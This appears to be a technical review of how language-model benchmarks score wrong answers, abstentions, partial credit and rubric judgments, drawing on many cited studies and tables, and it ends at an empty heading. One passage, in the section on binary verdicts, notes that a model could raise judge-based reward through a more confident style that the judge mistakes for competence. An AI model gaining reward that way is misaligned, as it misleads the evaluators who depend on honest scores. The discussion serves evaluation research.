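Researchers have argued most carefully about how a wrong answer should be scored compared with "I don't know". Under binary scoring, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is therefore never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. They argue that developers who select and train models for high accuracy end up with models that guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the argument is strongest for multiple-choice questions, where even a random choice among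 four options earns 0.25 on average.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge that grades responses from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a false answer.

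The usual remedy is to subtract L points for a wrong answer, while a right answer earns 1 and an abstention 0. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the evaluator sets

L = t / (1 − t).

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

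Since only ratios of differences between scores matter, the evaluator can get the same ranking by scoring a wrong answer 0, an abstention t and a right answer 1. A penalty of 3 for a wrong answer is therefore equivalent to 75% credit for saying "I don't know". The threshold t is also the answer to the gamble question above, so an evaluator who knows how confident a model should be before it answers can use that confidence level as the credit for abstaining.

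Examiners have long used such penalties, for example in India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. An early example for language models was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. Its grader sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and its creators suggested using an average score that penalizes incorrect answers. Many people nevertheless report only SimpleQA accuracy, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

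The penalty for wrong answers can change how real models rank. In tests on SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but any penalty above about 0.08 per wrong answer ranks GPT-5-mini first.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether scoring can discourage developers from reducing errors. They had each of four models answer every question twice and abstain if the same model judged the two answers inconsistent. These are the scores without and with this check:

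| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 1 with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. But at a penalty of 1, the check raises every score. Without the check, the penalty moves Claude Opus 4.5 from last place to second, though its lead over GPT-5 and Grok 4 is small.

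### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric," in which the prompt includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. If the penalty is hidden, the prompt doesn't indicate how cautious a model should be, and a model that suits one penalty will do worse under another. An open rubric tests whether a model can adjust its caution to the stakes.

Telling a cautious model that errors carry no penalty can show that it is able to answer more questions correctly than its original accuracy suggests. With this prompt, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

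The models adjusted too little when penalties were high. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the table scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than they would have scored by answering "I don't know" to every question.

An evaluator can also avoid choosing a single penalty by averaging over all thresholds. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model states its confidence p along with its answer. The scoring program counts the answer at every threshold below p and an abstention at every threshold above it. Let v be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With credit t for abstaining, the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

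pv + (1 − p²)/2.

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2pv − p², which equals v − (p − v)², the binary score minus the squared error that the Brier score uses. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at a stated confidence of 0.9, but only −0.09 at 0.3. Weighting all thresholds equally, as this formula does, is still a choice. An evaluator of medical advice would probably give the high thresholds more weight.

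### Benchmarks that penalise errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) scores answers to 6,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Right answers count +1, wrong ones −1, and partly right answers and abstentions 0. The score is the average multiplied by 100. The model is told in the prompt that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but not how large the penalty is.

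When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 points, although its accuracy of 36% was below the 39% of GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 49% of all questions, which puts its score near −10.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation, but it follows from the penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a model that is wrong more often than right is worse than having no model. An evaluator who finds that conclusion absurd for a particular use should choose a smaller penalty.

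In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.80% of the questions, but Llama gave false answers to 30.00% and Gemma to 58.67%. The two models tie if scored on accuracy alone, while Llama scores higher under any weights that give an abstention more credit than a false answer.

Abstaining too often also makes a model less useful. On the same benchmark, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. *Know2Guess* (2026) separates justified from needless abstention by including questions that a model should decline. Qwen3-8B declined all of those, but also 36% of the questions it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined. With separate categories, an evaluator can give credit only for justified abstentions.

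*KARL* (2026) uses a reliability score that puts more weight on errors when a model answers often and more on right answers when it abstains often. This discourages both extremes without a fixed penalty. But the value of one answer depends on all the model's other answers, so the score isn't a weighted average of categories. The formulas for the posterior mean and variance therefore don't apply.

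### Objections to penalties

Penalties for wrong answers magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. If each error caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would score 0.94 under binary scoring but only 0.35 with a penalty of 9. Evaluators who want large penalties therefore need an answer key with very few errors.

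The same paper gives two reasons to doubt that new scoring rules can achieve much. Companies decide how cautious a model should be when they build it into a medical or legal product, and a benchmark's rules directly affect training only if developers train on that benchmark. Kalai and colleagues would reply that developers choose data and methods by their benchmark scores even when they don't train on the questions. Neither paper measures how much benchmark scores influence those choices.

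Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, which limits their proposal. A model that handles stated penalties well may still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question. The harm from a wrong answer also depends on the subject, since a wrong expansion of an acronym matters less than a wrong weight limit for an elevator. Right, wrong and "I don't know" are also crude categories for an answer such as "probably 1912, but check".

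*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with a fixed penalty sets one confidence threshold and so produces only one balance between accuracy and the share of questions answered. A developer who needs a different balance has to train another model or make the threshold adjustable.

### Weights from physicians

For HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for responses to health conversations and weighted each one between −10 and +10 points. A judge decides which criteria a response meets. The response's score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the total positive points possible for that conversation.

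Suppose a conversation has three positive criteria: advising emergency care (10 points), asking about other symptoms (5) and using clear language (5). A fourth criterion subtracts 8 points for recommending a dangerous dose. A response that meets all four criteria scores (20 − 8)/20 = 0.60.

Dividing by the total positive points means that points aren't comparable between conversations. Asking about symptoms is worth a quarter of the score in this example, but a 5-point criterion is worth only a tenth in a conversation with 50 positive points. Averaging the conversation scores then gives each conversation the same influence, whether it is about a cold or a heart attack.

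Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, use expert-written criteria for general reasoning but weight them by the judge's confidence. For each criterion, the judge gives a score and a confidence between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the two and averages the products over all the criteria. A response that fully meets four criteria, judged with confidence 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.6, scores 0.8. The judge's doubt therefore lowers the score in the same way as partly failing a criterion. Patel and colleagues also give more weight to questions that separate strong models from weak ones. This helps to measure ability precisely, but a question can separate models well without being important to any user.

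### Weights from an exam authority

Vietnam's national school-leaving exam has included questions with four true-or-false statements since 2025. A candidate who judges 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them correctly gets 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points. Three correct judgments thus earn half a point, whereas proportional credit would give 0.75. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, applied this rule to eight models, which earned 0.020 to 0.159 points less per question than under proportional credit. Here are five of them:

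| Model | Proportional credit per question | Official marks per question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.967 | 0.948 | 0.020 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.935 | 0.881 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.926 | 0.884 | 0.042 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.842 | 0.735 | 0.108 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.756 | 0.597 | 0.159 |

Claude Sonnet 5 judged more statements correctly than Qwen3.5-27B but earned slightly lower marks, because its mistakes were spread over more questions. A gap of 0.003 on fewer than 90 questions is too small to show which model is better, but the marking rule clearly affects how large the differences look. On the 2025 history exam, the rule moved Qwen3.5-27B from the 90th to the 77th percentile of human candidates.

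How errors are grouped across questions can matter more than how many there are. On the 2026 biology exam, Qwen3.5-27B judged 11 of 16 statements correctly (3, 2, 3 and 3 in the four questions) and earned 1.75 points. A fixed pattern of answers, chosen without reading the exam, also got 11 right (2, 4, 1 and 4) but earned 2.35 points.

The rule doesn't discourage guessing, because each additional correct judgment adds points and wrong ones carry no penalty. Flipping a coin for every statement earns an average of 0.306 points per question. The low mark for three correct statements instead reflects the view that a fully correct set is worth much more than a nearly correct one. This suits a task such as checking the steps of a proof, where one mistake can ruin the whole result. Proportional credit would suit a set of four unrelated facts.

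### Hard requirements

When an evaluator adds up points, enough good features can make up for any fault. In the HealthBench example, the response with the dangerous dose scores 0.60, higher than the 0.50 for a safe response that only advises emergency care.

A hard requirement prevents this by putting every response that breaks it in the worst category. Strict Compliance, for example, treats a right answer without a box as wrong. A small fault then gets the same score as a complete failure, so hard requirements make the most sense for faults that make a response useless or harmful.

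Even then, averaging lets good responses make up for bad ones. If a dangerous response has a weight of −10 and a good one +1, ten good responses cancel out one dangerous response. A finite weight can't represent the view that no number of good responses makes up for a dangerous one. An evaluator who held that view would refuse any gamble that included a chance of danger, however small.

The alternative is to set a limit first and rank only the models that meet it. For example, an evaluator might require a 95% probability that a model's rate of dangerous responses is below 1%. Under a uniform prior, a model meets this condition if it gives about 300 independent responses and none are dangerous.

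### Choosing weights after seeing the results

Whenever two models lead at different levels of merit, someone who already knows the results can pick weights that favour either one. In the SimpleQA comparison, a penalty of 0.05 puts o4-mini first and a penalty of 0.10 puts GPT-5-mini first, and neither value looks suspicious. With a dozen schemes and a free choice of weights for each, a developer could probably find a combination that favours its own model, and the credible interval would be just as narrow as for weights chosen in advance.

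Hariri and colleagues warn that evaluators could misuse their method by choosing schemes, priors or samples selectively, and ask them to document any priors they choose. Documentation helps less if it covers only the published version, since readers can't see how many others the evaluator tried. It is safer to fix the weights before the run and record the gambles or costs used to set them. Publishing the share of completions in each category also lets readers apply their own weights and find the point where the ranking changes.

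## Does a graded score tell more than right or wrong?

Finer grades are worth having if they lead to better decisions than right-or-wrong marks do, such as which model to use or which of several answers to keep. But they also give a judge more ways to be wrong. Researchers have studied both effects, though mostly in separate experiments.

### Rankings from a single trial

Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested eight scoring schemes on 11 models and the 120 problems from four contests, with 80 trials per problem. For each scheme, they drew one trial of each problem, ranked the models by score, and compared the result with two rankings over all 80 trials, one by accuracy and one by the scheme's own score. They did this for 80 draws. The table gives the average Kendall's tau and the standard deviation between draws.

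| Scheme | What it uses besides correctness | Agreement with accuracy ranking | Agreement with own full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | confidence | 0.856 ± 0.076 | 0.861 ± 0.066 |
| Efficiency-Adjusted | length | 0.850 ± 0.070 | 0.875 ± 0.057 |
| Format Aware | box | 0.849 ± 0.071 | 0.881 ± 0.064 |
| Balanced Composite | box and confidence | 0.843 ± 0.075 | 0.877 ± 0.067 |
| OOD Robustness | unusual prompts | 0.840 ± 0.071 | 0.892 ± 0.063 |
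| Rare Event | unusual prompts and abstention | 0.838 ± 0.073 | 0.888 ± 0.065 |
| Verifier-Calibrated | verifier's probability of "correct" | 0.832 ± 0.076 | 0.877 ± 0.067 |
| Verifier-Only | verifier's label, in place of correctness | 0.824 ± 0.071 | 0.897 ± 0.068 |

Eleven models form 55 pairs. If no models tie, each pair that two rankings order differently lowers tau by 2/55, or about 0.036. A single-trial Verifier-Only ranking therefore differs from the full Verifier-Only ranking in about three pairs and from the accuracy ranking in about five. A single-trial Conservative ranking differs from the full Conservative ranking in about four pairs, and from the accuracy ranking also in about four.

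These gaps are small compared with the variation between draws. The best and worst schemes differ by 0.032 in their agreement with accuracy, which is less than one pair of models, while the standard deviation between draws is about two pairs. Someone who ran the benchmark once would hardly notice the difference. The averages are more precise. If the 80 draws are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 0.012, so it probably doesn't come from which trials were drawn, but it could still be specific to these 11 models and 120 problems.

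The comparison doesn't include plain right-or-wrong scoring of the same 11 models, so it can't show whether any scheme gives a more stable ranking than accuracy does. For a larger group of 20 models, the paper reports a tau of 0.865 between the accuracy ranking from one trial and the ranking from 80 trials.

Among the 25 schemes that Hariri and colleagues designed, those that agreed better with their own full ranking tended to agree less with accuracy. The paper concludes that the extra signals make single-trial rankings steadier but less aligned with correctness. A verifier that always favours one model's style of answer could have this effect.

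### Is accuracy a fair yardstick?

Agreement with accuracy is a fair test of Verifier-Only, because the verifier is supposed to recognise correct answers, but a poor test of Efficiency-Adjusted, which is meant to rank some models differently from accuracy. Perfect agreement would make Efficiency-Adjusted redundant, and a lower tau could mean either that it measures something useful or that it adds errors.

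A graded score that agrees closely with its own full ranking may still not measure quality well. For example, ranking models by the average length of their completions would probably give a very stable order that had little to do with quality. Hariri and colleagues found a similar case with Nanson's rule, a voting rule that repeatedly eliminates the models with below-average scores. It had a tau of 0.892 with its own full ranking but only 0.807 with the accuracy ranking.

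An evaluator can't always choose between two ranking methods by collecting more data. Hariri and colleagues construct an example with three models and eight questions in which one model has the highest average accuracy but another ranks first under the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates each model's strength from its wins over the others. Repeating the same results any number of times leaves both rankings unchanged, because the methods measure different things. To test Efficiency-Adjusted, an evaluator would need an outside measure, such as whether its top-ranked model solves new problems at a lower cost than the most accurate model.

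The accuracy ranking also contains near-ties. When Hariri and colleagues added one greedy completion per problem to the 80 sampled ones, Verifier-Only's agreement with the accuracy ranking rose from 0.824 to 0.870, equivalent to more than one pair of models switching order. Such a small addition can only reorder models that are almost equally accurate, so some of the disagreement involves pairs whose accuracy barely differs.

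Much of the agreement between the graded schemes and accuracy follows from the schemes' weights. Under Efficiency-Adjusted, with separate length thresholds for each model, a model with accuracy p scores about 0.07 + 0.86p if length is unrelated to correctness and no completions are invalid, so the scheme ranks models in the same order as accuracy. The AIME 2024 results fit this pattern. For six of the eight schemes, agreement with accuracy and agreement with the scheme's own full ranking were identical to three decimals, which suggests that these schemes and accuracy put the 11 models in the same order after 80 trials.

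Verifier-Only's ranking agreed less with the accuracy ranking on the Harvard-MIT tournament (tau of 0.753) and the Brown University contest (0.734) than on AIME 2024 (0.813) and AIME 2025 (0.805). Conservative, Efficiency-Adjusted and Format Aware had taus above 0.80 on all four. Hariri and colleagues suggest that the verifier is less reliable on harder problems. That fits the Harvard-MIT tournament, where the 20 models averaged 33%, but they averaged higher on the Brown contest (59%) than on AIME 2025 (53%).

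The form of the answers may matter more. Unlike AIME, the other two contests also have answers such as fractions and roots. Both the verifier and the exact-match rule can misjudge these, so we can't tell from the lower tau which of them made the mistakes.

### Which models change places

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri and colleagues compared model rankings under their selected scoring schemes, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ranked first under all of them. Its lead over the second model was largest under Conf-Wrong Penalty and smallest under Verifier-Only. The lowest-ranked models also stayed in the same positions. Three schemes that deal with format or length (Format Aware, Length-Robust and Strict Compliance) gave similar rankings.

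The changes were in the middle. OpenThinker2-32B narrowly passed the medium-effort version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b under a scheme based on the verifier's probabilities. Under schemes that reward well-placed confidence, the high-effort version of gpt-oss-20b passed OpenThinker2-32B. These changes are what one would hope to see from schemes that measure different qualities, but the same models also change places under plain accuracy when the contest changes. These are their accuracy ranks among 20 models:

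| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Harvard-MIT | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 5 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 8 | 9 | 7 | 3 |

Both versions of gpt-oss-20b beat OpenThinker2-32B on three contests but rank eight or nine places below it on the fourth. Their order in the combined results therefore depends heavily on the mix of problems, and a small change in the scoring can reverse it. An evaluator who only wants to know which of these models is best at contest mathematics learns little from the graded schemes beyond what accuracy already shows.

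### Choosing the best of several proofs

Grades may be more useful for choosing between answers than for ranking models. A mathematical proof can be mostly right with one gap, or contain only one useful idea, and competitions give marks for both. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 145 proof problems from six competitions and one proof of each problem from each of three models. Five experts with competition experience graded the 435 proofs from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for each problem. Two or more experts graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

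The researchers then looked for a judge that would reproduce these grades. Given only the problem and the proof, OpenAI's o3 gave grades that differed from the experts' by 1.68 points on average and were usually too high. With a reference solution and the marking scheme, its average error fell to 0.96. The final grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both documents and takes the median grade, which gives an average error of 0.93.

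To test whether such grades help in choosing a proof, the researchers had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025. Human experts graded all 464 proofs, and each automatic grader picked the proof it scored highest for each problem. By the experts' grades, ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14 out of 7, compared with 2.48 for a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect. The best proofs for each problem averaged 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the binary grader's picks and the best proofs.

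A binary grader does badly here because it produces ties. Suppose four proofs deserve 1, 3, 5 and 5 points, and the binary grader rejects all of them. The choice among them is then random and averages 3.5 points, whereas an accurate graded judge picks a proof worth 5. Sets with no acceptable proof are common, since even the strongest of the three models scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the original 145 problems. When a binary grader accepts several proofs, it also doesn't distinguish an adequate one from an excellent one.

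The number of grades probably doesn't account for the whole gap between ProofGrader and the binary grader. ProofGrader had a marking scheme, a reference solution and five runs, whereas Ma and colleagues describe the binary grader as naive. Fine grades without a marking scheme also led to clearly worse choices. Averaging points out of 7 also gives a grader credit for picking partial solutions, but someone who needs a complete proof would rather know how often each grader picked one.

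ProofGrader also chose better proofs than o3 did when o3 compared them in pairs, even when o3 compared every possible pair (120 comparisons for 16 proofs). This supports grading each proof on its own, although ProofGrader again had more information.

Ma and colleagues' results on the original 435 proofs give a cleaner test of finer grades, since the mean and median are computed from the same five whole-number grades. The median is always a whole number, but the mean can fall in between, which makes it the finer score. The mean ordered the three proofs of each problem more like the experts did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.578 compared with 0.540 for the median, but it was within one point of the experts' grade less often (69.7% vs. 77.7%).

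### What a third grade can reveal

In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) asks which changes in a model's answers can never affect pass-or-fail verdicts. This matters most when developers use a judge's verdicts as the reward in training, because those changes can't affect the reward either.

In Cole's model, the judge places each answer on a hidden scale for each criterion and passes it if it lies above a cutoff. Now suppose that training stretches the scores away from the cutoff, so that every answer ends up 1.5 times as far from it as before. With the cutoff at 60, three answers might change like this:

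| Score before | Score after | Pass or fail | Grade before, with a second cutoff at 40 | Grade after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | pass both times | met | met |
| 45 | 37.5 | fail both times | partly met | not met |
| 20 | 0 | fail both times | not met | not met |

The two failing answers have become worse, but no verdict changes because no answer crosses the cutoff at 60. Adding a third grade, with a boundary at 40, shows the change because the second answer drops below that boundary.

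The argument also works for whole distributions. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and 16% of answers pass a cutoff of 60. The mean could be 50 with a standard deviation of 10, or 40 with a standard deviation of 20, because 60 is one standard deviation above the mean in both cases. Adding a second cutoff at 40 distinguishes them. In the first distribution, 68% of answers are graded partly met and 16% not met, compared with 34% and 50% in the second. Two cutoffs are enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation because each cutoff gives one equation.

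Cole proves the general result for several criteria, assuming that the scores are normally distributed and the cutoffs stay fixed. Stretching the scores around the pass mark doesn't change even the joint pattern of pass-or-fail verdicts, but it does change the joint pattern of grades when every criterion has three grades. A fourth or fifth grade isn't needed to detect the stretching, and each adds another cutoff that has to stay fixed. With seven criteria, moving from three to five grades also raises the number of possible grade patterns from 2,187 to 78,125.

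Cole tested the idea on answers from a small Qwen model in training, graded by a larger one on seven criteria. The questions came from MATH (competition problems) and SciBench (university science). After fitting the threshold model to 8,192 early answers per dataset, Cole stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, which gave 14 cases. The pass-or-fail verdicts stayed the same in all 14, as the proof implies. With three grades and 1,024 answers, a statistical test detected the stretch at least 96.5% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. This detection rate is an upper limit, because the test used the exact distributions before and after the stretch, which an evaluator would have to estimate.

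The stretches were artificial, so the experiment shows that the blind spot exists but not that it comes up in ordinary training. Cole searched the training runs for natural changes that harmed accuracy while the verdicts looked like ordinary improvement, and found none that matched exactly. The judge's cutoffs also appeared to drift during training by more than sampling error would explain. If a judge becomes stricter about "partly met", the share of that grade changes even when the answers don't. The judge gave the middle grade in only about 17% of ratings, and in 7% for one criterion, which makes its cutoffs harder to estimate.

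Another part of the model failed on HealthBench, the health conversations described earlier. Cole distinguishes ordinary improvement from other changes by assuming that a single underlying quality moves all criteria together. The table shows how far the predictions from this assumption, and from the simpler one that nothing changed, were from the actual later share of answers at each grade, so lower numbers are better.

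| Dataset | One shared quality | No change |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.119 | 0.322 |
| SciBench | 0.076 | 0.314 |
| HealthBench | 0.142 | 0.106 |

On HealthBench, assuming no change was more accurate. Cole suggests that clinical tasks vary so much that a model improves on individual criteria rather than on all of them together. This failed prediction undermines any attempt to recognise ordinary improvement in those grades, but it doesn't affect the point about stretching around a pass mark, which holds for any distribution.

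Even a continuous score can't distinguish real improvement from another change that raises every criterion in the same proportions. A more confident writing style could have this effect if the judge mistook it for competence. Cole constructed two sets of grades for MATH that had identical patterns but whose predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Detecting such a difference requires outside evidence, such as reference answers that the judge doesn't have.

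### Do judges agree with humans less on finer scales?

The main argument for binary verdicts is that judges and humans agree on them more often. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with systems that search the web and write long reports. They compared a judge's verdicts with human ones on 2,593 criteria that human experts had written for 101 research requests. Agreement, measured by macro-F1, was about 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and fell to 0.53 to 0.57 with a third grade for partly met criteria. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity.

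The drop is real but smaller than it looks. If all grades are equally common, random guessing gets a macro-F1 of about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. By that rough standard, the judges were about half the way from chance to perfect agreement with two grades and a third of the way with three. Macro-F1 also doesn't account for the size of an error. A judge that says "partly met" when the human says "fully met" is off by only half a point, while a wrong binary verdict is always off by a full point.

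In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 short chatbot conversations on six criteria. On factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion, it matched the reference label 87% of the time. On four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. When it was wrong, it tended to choose levels nearer the ends of the scale.

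That doesn't prove yes-or-no criteria are more reliable, because factual accuracy may be easier to judge than helpfulness. Rao and Callison-Burch also measured agreement beyond chance with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.72 for naturalness and 0.64 for factual accuracy, though the naturalness figure includes partial credit for near misses. A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, so the labels are weaker evidence than human grades would be. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend binary criteria where there is a clear threshold and ordered levels where differences in degree are meaningful.

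A judge can err in opposite directions on different scales. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge called Jev was too generous with yes-or-no criteria and mostly too strict with ordered ones. The two sets of criteria also differed in subject area and source of labels, so the scale may not be the cause.

The range of the scale also affects how closely model scores match human ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which falls when two raters rank items differently and also when one gives higher scores than the other. The average human and model scores agreed best on the 0 to 5 scale and worst on the 0 to 10 scale.

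The 0 to 100 scale didn't come last, but the experiment can't show whether having fewer levels helps. Li and colleagues let raters use fractions on every scale, so they varied the range of the numbers rather than the number of possible grades, and they didn't include a binary scale. The best range also differed between tasks. When they converted each model's scores to a common range, the scores were consistent across the three scales for well-defined tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same, but much less consistent for open-ended ones, such as rating a summary. Scores from a 0 to 10 judge and a 0 to 100 judge therefore aren't interchangeable, even after conversion.

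A detailed marking guide can make partial credit workable. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon et al., 2026) compared four models with three instructors on 1,200 exam answers, each a short computer command. Such answers are often partly right, as when a student picks the correct command but leaves out an option. With the guide, Gemini 3.0 Pro reached an intraclass correlation of 0.888 with the instructors. The guide mattered more than the choice of model. Agreement fell as the questions became harder, from commands that only display files to those that manage running processes.

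Agreement on single verdicts doesn't show which format gives the better total score. Three-grade verdicts can be right less often than two-grade ones and still carry more information, as the mean of ProofGrader's five runs did. An evaluator can also merge three grades into two afterwards, but can't recover a middle grade the judge never gave. The most informative test would be to have the same judge grade the same answers in both formats, then compare how well the two totals predict an outside measure of quality.

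### Adding up yes-or-no criteria

Many evaluators avoid choosing between graded and binary scores by asking a judge many yes-or-no questions about each answer and adding up the results. With 20 equally weighted criteria, the total has 21 possible values. Random mistakes also partly cancel out. If each of the 20 verdicts has a 15% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the mistakes give the total a standard deviation of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single pass-or-fail verdict with the same error rate is off by a full point 15% of the time.

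Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch's open-source program, follows this approach but also accepts criteria with several levels. It sends each criterion to the judge in a separate request, so that a good impression on one doesn't influence the next, and requires a short explanation for every verdict. It combines the verdicts with HealthBench's formula and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

The judge can also mark a criterion as impossible to assess, and the evaluator decides how to count this. Suppose three criteria have weights of 10, 5 and 5, and the judge marks the first as met, the second as unmet and the third as impossible to assess. Leaving out the third gives a score of 10/15 = 0.67, and counting it as unmet gives 10/20 = 0.50.

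Rao and Callison-Burch first tested the program on university chemistry answers that humans had graded against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts matched the human ones in 78.0% of 819 decisions, and in 80.7% when it was given five graded examples. An older, much smaller model that other researchers had trained on this task reached 86.8%. About one in five of Gemini's verdicts was still wrong, so yes-or-no questions don't make a judge reliable by themselves.

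They then graded three research systems on 65 questions about AI research, with 931 criteria in total. Two judges gave these average scores:

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, though only Claude's verdicts showed a statistically significant difference between the top two. Gemini 3 Flash scored OpenAI's system 0.15 higher than Claude did, even after averaging over hundreds of criteria. Adding more criteria reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it can't remove a difference in strictness that affects most of the verdicts.

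A graded score also depends on how the evaluator combines the verdicts. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real user conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, reports the percentage of all criteria met across the whole benchmark, so questions with more criteria count for more. If a model meets all ten criteria for one question and neither of the two for another, it scores 83. Averaging the two questions equally would give 50.

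Separate verdicts also show where an answer falls short, which a single grade from 1 to 10 doesn't. Rao and Callison-Burch used such verdicts to improve the instructions for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that wrote reviews of ten scientific papers. Gemini 3 Flash graded the reviews on ten yes-or-no criteria, then revised the instructions using the list of failed criteria. The average score rose from 0.47 with a vague one-line instruction to 0.85, compared with 0.82 for instructions an expert prepared.

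When GPT-5.4-mini judged newly written reviews, the increase was smaller, from 0.58 to 0.74, and the expert's instructions scored slightly higher, at 0.78. Some of the original gain may have come from fitting how the first judge scores. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't compare this with a revision based on one overall grade, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the separate verdicts.

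## What can go wrong when one model judges another's answers?

A judge's approval means less when the tested model is often wrong, even if the judge's own error rates stay the same. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and grades 100 answers from each of two models:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 20 |
| Right answers that the verifier accepts | 72 | 18 |
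| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | 4 | 16 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 95% | 53% |
| Accuracy according to the verifier | 76% | 34% |

The verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 95% for the strong model but only 53% for the weak one. The weak model gives 80 wrong answers, so the verifier accepts almost as many wrong answers as right ones. The verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

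The verifier's mistakes also distort benchmark scores. They lower the strong model's score by 4 points and raise the weak model's by 14, which shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to 42. A model with accuracy p scores 0.2 + 0.7p with this verifier, so models keep their order as long as the verifier's error rates are the same for all of them.

The ranking of two models can change if the judge is more lenient with one of them. Suppose their accuracies are 60% and 62%. The verifier above would score them at 62.0% and 63.4%. If it accepted 30% of the first model's wrong answers instead of 20%, that model would score 66.0% and move ahead.

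These effects are small when the verifier has a reference answer and the answers are easy to compare. A verifier that accepts 97% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones has a precision of 89% even for the weak model. xVerify reached roughly this level of agreement on its own test set. The risk is greater when the judge has to work out for itself whether an answer is right.

### Judging without a reference answer

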